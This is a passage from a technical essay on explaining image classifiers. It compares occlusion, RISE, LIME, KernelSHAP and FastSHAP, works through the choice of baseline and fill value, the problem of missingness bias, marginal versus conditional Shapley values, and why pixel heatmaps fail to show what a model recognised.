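where Mₖ(i) is the value of mask k at that pixel, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value, here ½. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler reading. If we ignore the smooth edges, Sᵢ is the model's average output over the masks that keep pixel i.

Petsiuk and colleagues did not mask each pixel separately because scattered changes to pixel values can make a network's scores vary erratically, and because a 224 by 224 image would have 2 to the power 50,176 possible masks. The resulting heatmap has a value for every pixel, but the method masks cells about 32 pixels wide.

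The RISE paper includes a photograph of several sheep in which the network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the paper suggests that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The paper also applies RISE to a captioning system, using the probability of the next word as f, and obtains separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" without changing the method.

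### LIME

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model to the results of such queries and presents that model as the explanation. The simple model is called a *surrogate*. For an image, the procedure is:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Make random variants of the image. For each one, choose how many superpixels to keep, then which ones, and grey out the rest. A list z′ of ones and zeros records the choice.
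3. Run the classifier on every variant z to get f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight πₓ(z), which is larger the more the variant resembles the original image x.
5. Fit a weighted linear model g(z′) to the outputs and read off its coefficients.

In the general form of the objective, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

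L measures how badly the surrogate matches the classifier near x. D is a distance between images, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. Ω penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than K nonzero coefficients, and use K = 10 in their image example. In practice they first select K superpixels with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

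A coefficient of 0.3 on a superpixel that contains an ear means that variants close to the original score about 0.3 higher when they show the ear. The explanation can't express anything that doesn't divide into regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no list of present and absent superpixels would reveal the rule. A linear surrogate will also fit poorly if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing it to the user. I think anyone publishing a LIME map should do at least this.

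### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Occlusion removes a region from an otherwise complete image. But a region's effect depends on what else is visible, and Shapley values average over all the possibilities. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. For d regions, the Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S.

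The first bracket is the share of all d! orders of the regions in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three regions, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S is either one of the other two regions, and 1/3 when S contains both. The second bracket is the change in output when region i is added to S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that this is the right target for LIME as well. They consider every explanation that is a linear function of "present" and "absent" switches, and show that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

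- completeness, with the fully hidden image as the baseline;
- a feature already absent from the input scores zero;
- if the model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before to every set, its score doesn't fall.

LIME's weights came from intuition, and in general its coefficients violate the first or the third condition. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would satisfy all three. A variant with s of the d regions visible must get the weight

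π(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from d. The formula gives infinite weight to the full image and the fully hidden one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. With these weights and no complexity penalty, a linear regression returns the Shapley values. This is KernelSHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes an equivalent procedure: draw the variants with probabilities proportional to π, then fit an unweighted linear model.

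### Two regions and two models

Two models applied to a picture with two regions, A and B, illustrate how these methods differ. The first model outputs 1 if at least one region is visible and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 only if both regions are visible.

Occlusion hides one region at a time and measures how far the output falls. In the first model, the other region keeps the output at 1, so the fall is 0 for both regions. In the second, hiding either region drops the output to 0, so the fall is 1 for both.

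Each region's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the regions can be added. If either region suffices, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each region comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 0.5 in both models.

The same four images give these scores for the other methods:

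| Method | Either suffices (A, B) | Both needed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, all variants weighted equally | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for none, one and two hidden | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| RISE, each region kept half the time | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Occlusion can't distinguish a region that suffices by itself from one that the model ignores. If a slide contains two tumours and either alone would give a positive result, occlusion scores both at zero, the same as healthy tissue. Danese and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own method, which also starts by removing one region at a time.

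Shapley values do credit both tumours, but each tumour gets 0.5 whether the model outputs 1 when either is visible, outputs 1 only when both are visible, or adds 0.5 for each visible region. The value of 0.5 therefore doesn't show what would happen if region A were missing. The output would stay at 1 in the first model, fall to 0 in the second and fall to 0.5 in the third.

LIME's attributions depend on σ, which sets how steeply its weights fall off. If the weights are concentrated on nearly complete images, the attributions approach those of occlusion, and if the weights are equal, the attributions match the Shapley values in this case. Leaving σ at its default still selects a point between the two.

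RISE scores A and B higher in the first model than in the second, but only because its baseline is higher there. If we add a third region that neither model uses, RISE gives it the average output over all masks, which is 0.75 in the first model and 0.25 in the second. A and B score 0.25 above this baseline in both models, so a heatmap rescaled to run from its lowest value to its highest would look the same for both.

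All of these results are computed correctly, but each method measures something different. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to such choices. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With two regions, a reader can inspect all four outputs, but 50 regions form 1,225 pairs to check, as well as larger groups.

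### Counting the queries

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every set of regions, and d regions have 2^d sets. Ten regions require 1,024 runs. Fifty require about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand images a second. For an ordinary input image with 50,176 pixels, the number of runs has more than 15,000 digits. So nobody computes exact Shapley values per pixel for a general network, and KernelSHAP heatmaps normally score regions, with values estimated from a sample of the sets.

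The other methods are far cheaper. According to Danese and colleagues, occlusion with squares of side w on an image of side L takes 1 + (L/w)² runs if the squares don't overlap. The table applies this to an image of 224 by 224 pixels and adds the settings that Petsiuk and colleagues used in their comparison:

| Method | Runs of the model per image |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 16-pixel squares side by side | 197 |
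| Occlusion, 64-pixel squares moved 8 pixels at a time | 442 |
| LIME | 1,000 |
| RISE on VGG16 | 4,000 |
| RISE on ResNet50 | 8,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 regions | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Even 197 runs take much more computation than the single backward pass of a gradient map. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network.

Sampling works for KernelSHAP because some sets matter much more than others. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that most sets contribute little. With 50 regions, the 50 single-region sets have a combined weight of 1 under π, while the roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴ sets of 25 regions have a combined weight of only 0.08. A program can therefore query the model first on nearly empty and nearly complete images.

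Another sampling method adds the regions one by one in random orders and averages each region's effect. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) tested this method and the regression on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For the same number of queries, the regression came much closer to the true values.

### Sampling error and unstable explanations

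Any method that samples its variants gives slightly different results each time it is run. With 4,000 RISE masks, a given pixel is visible in about 2,000. If the model's output varies over those masks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the pixel's score has a standard error of 0.3/√2000, or about 0.007. A small object that raises the average output by 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

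Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times on ImageNet and found that its average test scores hardly changed between runs. But some of the individual maps were noisy, which they attributed to sampling, especially where objects differed in size. A steady average over thousands of images therefore doesn't guarantee that the map a user sees for one image is steady.

LIME has the same sampling error, and keeping only K superpixels adds instability. If K is 10 and the tenth and eleventh superpixels are nearly equal in importance, a new random draw can swap them, so a region highlighted in one run can be missing from the next. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples by proximity. I don't find this convincing. Weighting reduces the influence of distant samples, but it also effectively leaves fewer samples to average over. If 100 of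 1,000 samples have weight 1 and the other 900 have weight 0.01, the estimate is about as noisy as one from 119 equally weighted samples.

Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable but no more accurate. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) describe DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME that takes its neighbours from a cluster of real training examples. They add that local methods are often sensitive to how the neighbourhood is chosen, so removing the randomness doesn't establish which neighbourhood is right.

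Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, makes no new queries to the model. It uses a dataset that the model has already classified to check whether the input's value for a feature is more common in the predicted class than in the others. This is sensible for a column such as blood pressure. On images, DFAX treats each pixel position separately, which assumes that a position means the same thing in every picture. Their image tests use MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose 28 by 28 pictures of single digits and garments fit this assumption better than ordinary photographs do.

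Danese and colleagues (2026) compared the older methods on large images, using photographs of industrial parts from the Real-IAD collection and microscope slides of lymph nodes. The accuracy figure below is the probability that a point inside the marked defect or tumour scores higher on the map than a point outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Accuracy, industrial parts | Accuracy, tumour slides | Seconds for one slide |
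|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.823 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| LIME | 0.700 | 0.744 | 6,390 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.839 | 0.778 | 80.1 |
| RISE | 0.959 | 0.608 | 38,691 |

RISE is the best of the four on industrial parts and the worst on slides, where it took almost eleven hours. The slide classifier works on small tiles and can reuse its results for tiles that haven't changed. This probably explains why occlusion was so quick and why RISE, whose soft masks alter tiles all over the slide, was so slow. So the number of queries is only a rough guide to the running time.

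On the industrial parts, only 3.1% of RISE's total score fell inside the defects, against 2.9% for a random map and 29.8% for occlusion. RISE ranked the pixels well, but its background level gave each irrelevant pixel nearly as much score as a relevant one. These measures assume that the model uses the marked defect, so a low figure could also come from a faithful map of a model that relies on other parts of the image.

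### Learned estimators

Fitting a new regression for each image is wasteful when there are many to explain. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a second network, the explainer, to output estimated Shapley values in a single pass.

The obvious way to train it would be on images with known Shapley values, which nobody can afford to compute. FastSHAP avoids this by using the regression from KernelSHAP as its training loss. For a random image, class and set of visible regions S, the loss is

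(v(S) − v(nothing visible) − Σ φᵢ)²,

where the sum is over the regions in S and the φᵢ are the explainer's outputs. If the program draws S with the KernelSHAP weights and makes the outputs add up correctly, the true Shapley values minimise the average loss. Each training step therefore needs only a few queries, and the explainer learns from what images have in common.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP's accuracy on tabular data, where they could run KernelSHAP until it converged and treat the result as the correct answer. On three of the tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of one pass of FastSHAP. On photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, both methods scored a 14 by 14 grid of regions. KernelSHAP took 1,089.5 minutes for 1,000 images, or about 65 seconds each, and FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes. Training FastSHAP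 took 146 minutes, so it saves time overall after about 135 images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, training took longer, and FastSHAP saves time after about 1,500 images.

Nobody knows how close the image scores are to the true Shapley values, because calculating those exactly would require evaluating about 10⁵⁹ sets of the 196 regions. Jethani and colleagues instead removed the top-ranked regions and measured how fast the accuracy fell. FastSHAP did clearly better than KernelSHAP, but only slightly better than Grad-CAM, a method based on the network's inner feature maps. For images, they also dropped the step that makes the scores add up, so FastSHAP's image explanations are not guaranteed to satisfy completeness.

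By default, the v that FastSHAP explains comes from a third network, separate from the original classifier and the explainer, which is trained to predict the classifier's output from partly hidden images. This keeps hidden regions from distorting the classifier's output, but any error in the third network passes into the explanation.

Alkhatib and Lowry also compared FastSHAP with KernelSHAP and three gradient-based methods in their search for a part of the image large enough to preserve the prediction. At a set confidence level, such as 95%, FastSHAP generally needed the smallest area, and KernelSHAP needed a much larger one. With these areas, all five methods preserved the prediction about equally often.

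Lundberg and Lee proposed a different shortcut, Deep SHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's backward rules to combine Shapley values for small parts of a network. In the Imagenette test it took 6 minutes for 1,000 images and needed no training, but it requires access to the network's internals.

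## What a missing pixel should look like

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image to start from, and occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP need something to put in place of a region they have removed. Both kinds of method compare the model's output with what it would be if part of the picture were absent. On a hospital form, a nurse can leave the blood pressure field blank, but every pixel in a photograph must have some colour, and a convolutional network applies its filters across the whole grid and can't skip missing pixels. So a method that "removes" a pixel really gives it another colour, often black, which the network processes like any other colour.

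### An edge detector with three baselines

A simple model can detect edges by measuring the contrast between two neighbouring pixels, f = |x₁ − x₂|, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For a white pixel beside a black one, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 1.

With a black baseline, (0, 0), Integrated Gradients follows a line along which only the first pixel changes. The gradient on that line is (1, −1), so the attributions are (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 for the white pixel and (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 for the black one. The gradient is the same for the other two baselines, but the differences from the baseline are not:

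| Baseline | White pixel | Black pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model and the image are the same in every row. All three totals are correct, so we can't use completeness to tell which row is right. Switching to occlusion or Shapley values wouldn't help either, because they give exactly the same numbers if they use these colours as fill values. For example, covering the white pixel with black lowers the output from 1 to 0, while covering the black pixel with black changes nothing.

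Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to an ImageNet classifier. The attribution map for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale, because those pixels don't differ from the baseline and the factor xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is zero. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

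Tables have this problem too when a number stands for a missing value. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is all zeros, the explanation gives blood sugar no credit for the prediction that this patient is in danger. A doctor can easily fix this by choosing a normal blood sugar level as the baseline, but nobody can say what value is normal for a single pixel, such as the one at row 112, column 112.

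### Shifting the pixel values

Some methods have a baseline that the user never chose. Gradient times input multiplies by the pixel's value, so its baseline is implicitly 0, and the colour that 0 represents depends on how the programmer coded the pixels. Suppose the edge detector's pixels run from −1 for black to 0 for white. The same picture is now (0, −1), and the detector's output doesn't change because it depends only on the difference between the pixels. But gradient times input changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

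Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this on a real classifier. They trained a network to read handwritten digits coded from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. The only difference between the networks was in the biases of the first layer:

b₂ = b₁ − w · m,

where m is the shift, here −1 for every pixel. This cancels the shift exactly, so both networks have the same weights and the same outputs, and both are 98.3% accurate. The maps compared as follows:

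| Method | Same map for both networks? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Yes |

Kindermans and colleagues propose *input invariance*, the requirement that a transformation of the input that makes no difference to the model should make no difference to the explanation. Their result is a serious objection to gradient times input and to the relevance rule they tested, which both have a baseline of 0 built in. It is a weaker objection to Integrated Gradients, because if the user shifts the baseline along with the images, every difference xᵢ − x̃ᵢ and every gradient stays the same, so the map does too. The problem arises when the user specifies the baseline as a number rather than as a picture.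 This mistake is easy to make because many programs subtract the average colour from a photograph before passing it to the network, after which an array of zeros represents a mid-toned image, not a black one.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Partly blacked-out photographs cause a further problem, because the model's training data probably contained nothing like them. Researchers call such images *off-distribution*. The model has not learned to treat a black square as missing information, so it may treat the square as part of the scene.

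Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the treatment of missing pixels matters. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of the patches. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they blacked the patches out. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped them altogether, which is the closest equivalent in images to leaving a field blank. A transformer can run without some of its patches because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. The program labels every token with its position before deleting the unwanted ones, so the rest keep their labels.

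When half the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted heavily towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. The ResNet labelled versions of a flatworm photograph as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes, as they were for the complete photographs.

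Losing part of the object can't explain most of this, because the ResNet changed its predictions quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. They also measured how closely each new prediction was related to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer's mistakes were more sensible, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

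When a method covers part of an image with a black square, the fall in the model's score combines the effect of losing what was there with the effect of adding the square. This is called *missingness bias*. A heatmap shows only the combined effect. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) point out in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that these explanations can also be deliberately manipulated to mislead, because the methods query the model on artificial images.

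The choice of fill colour strongly affected LIME's explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, the explanations agreed little better than random ones. On the transformer, they agreed perfectly because patches were dropped and there was no fill colour to vary, so the agreement is not evidence that they were right.

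Some of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture rather than from dropping patches. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer as well, it still had much less bias than the ResNet, though more than with dropped patches. But blacking out areas can still change a transformer's answer. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned one to find tumours in brain scans, and it correctly answered "tumour" for a complete scan but "healthy" when irrelevant areas were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. Someone who can only send images to a model cannot drop its tokens, so they still have to choose what to fill the missing pixels with.

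### Other fills

Replacing black with the dataset's average colour, or with random colours, still leaves hard-edged squares in the image. Jain and colleagues tried both and got much the same bias as with black.

Blurring the region avoids the hard edges, and it reduced the ResNet's bias without removing it. But blur leaves information behind. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it, so a model may be able to as well. A blurred baseline for Integrated Gradients also gives more credit to fine detail. A pixel that closely resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is small however much the model depends on that pixel.

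Danese and colleagues use a coarser version of this idea in their search for tumours and defects, replacing each removed pixel with the average colour of its cell in a 16 by 16 grid. On photographs of industrial parts, this put 9.3 percentage points more of the positive attribution inside the box around the defect than a constant grey did, and cut the average number of search queries from 143 to 98. However, this method leaves a cell of one solid colour unchanged, so a plain red cell gets no attribution even if the model recognises a stop sign partly by its red.

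Random noise has no such link to the original, but it treats neighbouring pixels as independent, which in photographs they almost never are. Another option is to use real photographs. *Expected Gradients* draws many training images as baselines and averages the results:

Rᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃ + α(x − x̃)),

over random training images x̃ and random positions α between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the training images. No single colour loses its credit everywhere, and for the edge detector, averaging over one black and one white baseline gives 0.5 to each pixel. But halfway along the path the model sees two unrelated photographs superimposed, which is also off-distribution. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) adds that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably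 because the background of a photograph nearly always differs from the background of some other photograph.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared these baselines by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how fast the score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives. But when the test removed pixels by blurring them, the blurred baseline did just as well. The test also has to replace the removed pixels with something, so it may favour maps made with a similar replacement. The researchers don't name a best baseline.

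### Painting in what might have been there

Inpainting gives the most realistic replacement for missing pixels. A generative model uses the visible part of a photograph to fill the gap with plausible content, so the classifier receives an image without holes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes inpainting and blurring as good candidates for erasing information, but notes that the choice of inpainter is another setting, with its own problems.

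The main problem is that the inpainter has also learned what the world looks like, and this affects the heatmap. Suppose a classifier identifies zebras entirely by the head. If a method removes the head but leaves the striped body, the inpainter fills the gap with another zebra's head. The classifier's score hardly falls, so the heatmap assigns the head little importance. A different inpainter might fill the gap with grass, and the heatmap would then assign all the importance to the head.

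Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, generate the whole baseline. They work with medical images, where an absence can itself be the symptom. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, for instance, disease can show up as low values where a healthy patient has a wave of pressure. A baseline of zeros matches the diseased area, so Integrated Gradients gives that area the least credit when it should get the most. Their baseline is instead a generated healthy version of the same patient's image, which should have a low score for the disease, look like a real image, and stay close to the original.

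If the healthy version were perfect, differing from the original only where the disease is, all the credit would fall on diseased pixels, because the factor xᵢ − x̃ᵢ would be zero everywhere else. Under some assumptions about the model's smoothness, Geiger and colleagues prove that an imperfect version causes an error in the map of at most a constant times the distance between that version and the perfect one. On three medical datasets, they report maps that are more faithful and medically relevant than those from standard baselines.

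However, pixels that the generator leaves alone get zero credit, even if the classifier relies on them. For example, a classifier might rely on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan. If the generator leaves the stamp in place because healthy patients' scans have stamps too, the map can't show that reliance. The map may look more medically sensible partly because the generator has restricted it to medically sensible places.

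Sridhar and colleagues leave the black patches in and correct the model's output instead. If z is the list of logits for a masked image, they replace it with

Wz + b,

choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction matches, as often as possible, what the model predicted for the complete image. For two classes this takes only six numbers. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the image removed, because the bias grows with the size of the gap.

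They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. The measure, a KL divergence, is 0 if the proportions don't change and 0.19 if the model predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only a fifth of the masked ones. The correction often left less bias than retraining the model on masked inputs or modifying its architecture. On brain scans, it also improved LIME and SHAP explanations, in that the top-ranked regions alone preserved more of the model's confidence.

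This fix is easy and worth trying, but the measure is lenient. A model that guessed at random in the right proportions would score a perfect 0. Even a true blank helps only if the model has learned to treat it as missing. XGBoost, a program for decision trees, accepts tables with empty fields, but in another of their results, leaving fields empty made the bias worse on two medical tables.

### Marginal and conditional values

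Shapley values depend on v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are visible. Sarpong and Commey list three common definitions:

- *Single-reference*: the hidden features take their values from one baseline, such as a black image.
- *Marginal*: the hidden features take their values from reference images drawn at random, without regard to the visible ones, and v(S) is the average output.
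- *Conditional*: v(S) is the average output over images that agree with x on all the visible features.

The last two agree only if the features are independent. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same colour, black (0) half the time and white (1) the other half. One model outputs the first pixel's value and ignores the second. Another does the reverse. For an image in which both pixels are white, the Shapley values are:

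| Definition of v | Model that uses pixel 1 | Model that uses pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With marginal values, revealing the pixel that the model uses raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and revealing the other doesn't change it. With conditional values, revealing either pixel determines the colour of both, so whichever is revealed first adds 0.5 and the two share the credit.

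Marginal values therefore show which pixel the model reads, but computing them requires running the model on images with a white pixel beside a black one, which never occur in the data. Conditional values avoid these impossible images, but they give credit to a pixel that the model ignores, and they are the same for both models. Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

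Li and Ting call an attribution invalid if the method built it from inputs that mix one example's values with another's, because they consider the model's behaviour on such inputs irrelevant to its actual use. They accept that LIME and the usual sampled Shapley values have a different aim, describing the model over its whole input space, but they think this has limited practical use.

That seems too dismissive. If every scan from a cancer ward carries the same stamp, an auditor wants to know whether the model uses the tumour or the stamp, and conditional values would split the credit between them even if the model used only one. The difference would matter as soon as the hospital changed its stamps. But someone asking which parts of an image are informative about the prediction may be happy for both to get credit. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two attributions is correct is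 usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which properties the user wants. They ask authors to report the definition they used.

The choice matters more for photographs than for most tables, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly as alike as the two in the example. Conditional values are also much harder to compute for photographs. No dataset contains enough images that match a given photograph on half of its pixels, so the average has to come from a second model. This model can inpaint the hidden part many times so that the classifier's outputs can be averaged, or it can be a network trained on partly hidden images, as in FastSHAP. In both cases, retraining the second model can change the heatmap even though the classifier stays the same.

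## Why a score for each pixel does not say what the model recognised

Even with a chosen fill value, a settled definition of v(S) and no sampling error, a heatmap may still not show what the model recognised in the picture. The difficulty comes partly from pixels, partly from the functions that deep networks learn, and partly from the arithmetic of dividing credit among features, which also causes problems for tables of patient data.

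### Where the model looked

A bright patch over a dog's head could come from a model that recognises ears, fur texture or eye colour, because hiding the head would remove the evidence for any of them. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, describe this as the difference between where a model "looks" and what it "sees".

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, built a case where we know which feature the network relied on. They added a coloured patch to about 90% of the training photographs, red for cats and blue for dogs. The trained network was 96.5% accurate on test images that followed this rule, but only 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, so it was relying on colour. An ideal heatmap would highlight the patch, which would be a useful warning. But it would highlight the same pixels if the two kinds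 of patch had differed in texture instead. A viewer can guess that colour matters when the highlighted region is a plain red square, but a dog's head has many more features the network could be using.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps of the evidence for different classes, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the first explains why the picture might show a husky no better than the second explains why it might show a flute. Rudin adds that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. She expects maps for different classes to look alike often, because they tend to follow edges whatever the class.

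One photograph can't show how often the maps for two classes coincide, but they can coincide even if the method makes no errors. Suppose a unit h inside the network responds to the animal's head, the husky logit is 3h and the flute logit is −h. The gradients of the two logits are 3∇h and −∇h. A gradient saliency map shows absolute values, so if the program rescales each map to full brightness, the two maps are identical, although the head counts for one class and against the other. Keeping the signs would distinguish these two maps, but it would not distinguish the maps for two logits equal to 3h and h.

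### Patterns that no single pixel carries

Whether pixels form a stripe depends on how they compare with their neighbours. An attribution gives each pixel a single number, so it cannot record that relation. In the earlier example of two regions, the Shapley values were the same whether either region was enough on its own or the model needed both. When the features are pixels, even the model's outputs on every masked version of an image can fail to show which pattern it detects.

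Take a patch of four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them. Two models measure contrast in different directions:

- V = |a − b| + |c − d|, which responds to vertical stripes
- H = |a − c| + |b − d|, which responds to horizontal stripes

On a checkerboard where a and d are white (1) and b and c are black (0), both models output 2. If the baseline and fill value are mid-grey, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give 0.5 to every pixel for both models. The two models also have identical plain gradients.

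V and H give the same output for every partly greyed version of the checkerboard, because each visible pixel adds exactly 0.5 to the output of either model. Greying out more combinations of pixels therefore wouldn't tell the models apart. Scores for pairs of pixels wouldn't help either, since hiding two pixels always lowers the output by the sum of the falls from hiding each one alone. We need a different picture, such as a patch with a white left column and a black right column, for which V outputs 2 and H outputs 0.

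*The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* makes the related objection that gradient maps give only local and linear information, which is not enough to understand a network. V and H are different detectors, but they have the same linear approximation at the checkerboard.

### Pixels that duplicate one another

When neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, the credit each receives depends on how v is defined, as the last section showed. This similarity also affects which pixels the model learns to use.

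Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, and a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must output that brightness. Any weights that add up to 1 do this, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (5, −4). If both pixels are white and the baseline is black, the attributions equal the weights. These three models give the same output for every image that can occur, but the third assigns 5 to the first pixel and −4 to the second.

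The starting weights determine which solution training finds. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the pixel's value, so two identical pixels get identical changes, and the difference between their weights stays the same. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.3, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The attributions therefore depend partly on the random starting weights. This effect is probably smaller in real networks, because many training programs steadily shrink all the weights, which evens out such differences, and convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the image.

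A single map also can't show that a model has several sets of evidence, each sufficient for its output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention a method by Shitole and colleagues that combines several maps into a graph to show different minimal changes that would each alter the output.

### Noisy gradients: a failure of the method?

The gradient map of an ordinary classifier is usually full of speckle. One explanation is that the gradient is a bad summary of a deep network, because it changes so abruptly from one input to the next that we learn little from its value at any one image.

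Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in networks with a single input and a single output, whose gradients they could plot as a curve. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted gradually as the input changed, like a random walk. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, where the value at one point gives no clue to the value at the next. They call this *shattering*, and prove that in a plain ReLU network with L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is

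1/2^L.

The signal travels back through the network along paths of active units. A typical input activates half the units in each layer, but only a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Each layer therefore halves the share of paths the two inputs have in common, and after 24 layers the correlation between their signals is about one in 17 million. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, slow this decline. In residual networks with a standard normalisation step, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales down what each layer adds.

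These results apply to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, not why heatmaps are noisy. Their work shows that depth alone can produce meaningless speckle, but it does not show how much of it remains after a classifier is trained.

### Or a faithful map of invisible patterns?

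A map can also look like noise and be exactly right. Imagine a detector for greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels that computes

p(x) = Σ sᵢ × (xᵢ − 0.5),

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen at random once and then fixed. Suppose every photograph of one class carries a faint trace of this pattern, 0.01 brighter where sᵢ is +1 and 0.01 darker where it is −1. Nobody would notice, but the trace raises p by 0.01 × 50,176, or about 502. The rest of the photograph mostly cancels out, contributing around 56 in either direction if its pixels typically lie 0.25 from mid-grey. The detector is therefore almost perfectly accurate. Its gradient is the list of sᵢ, which looks like television static, and that is a correct account of what it uses.

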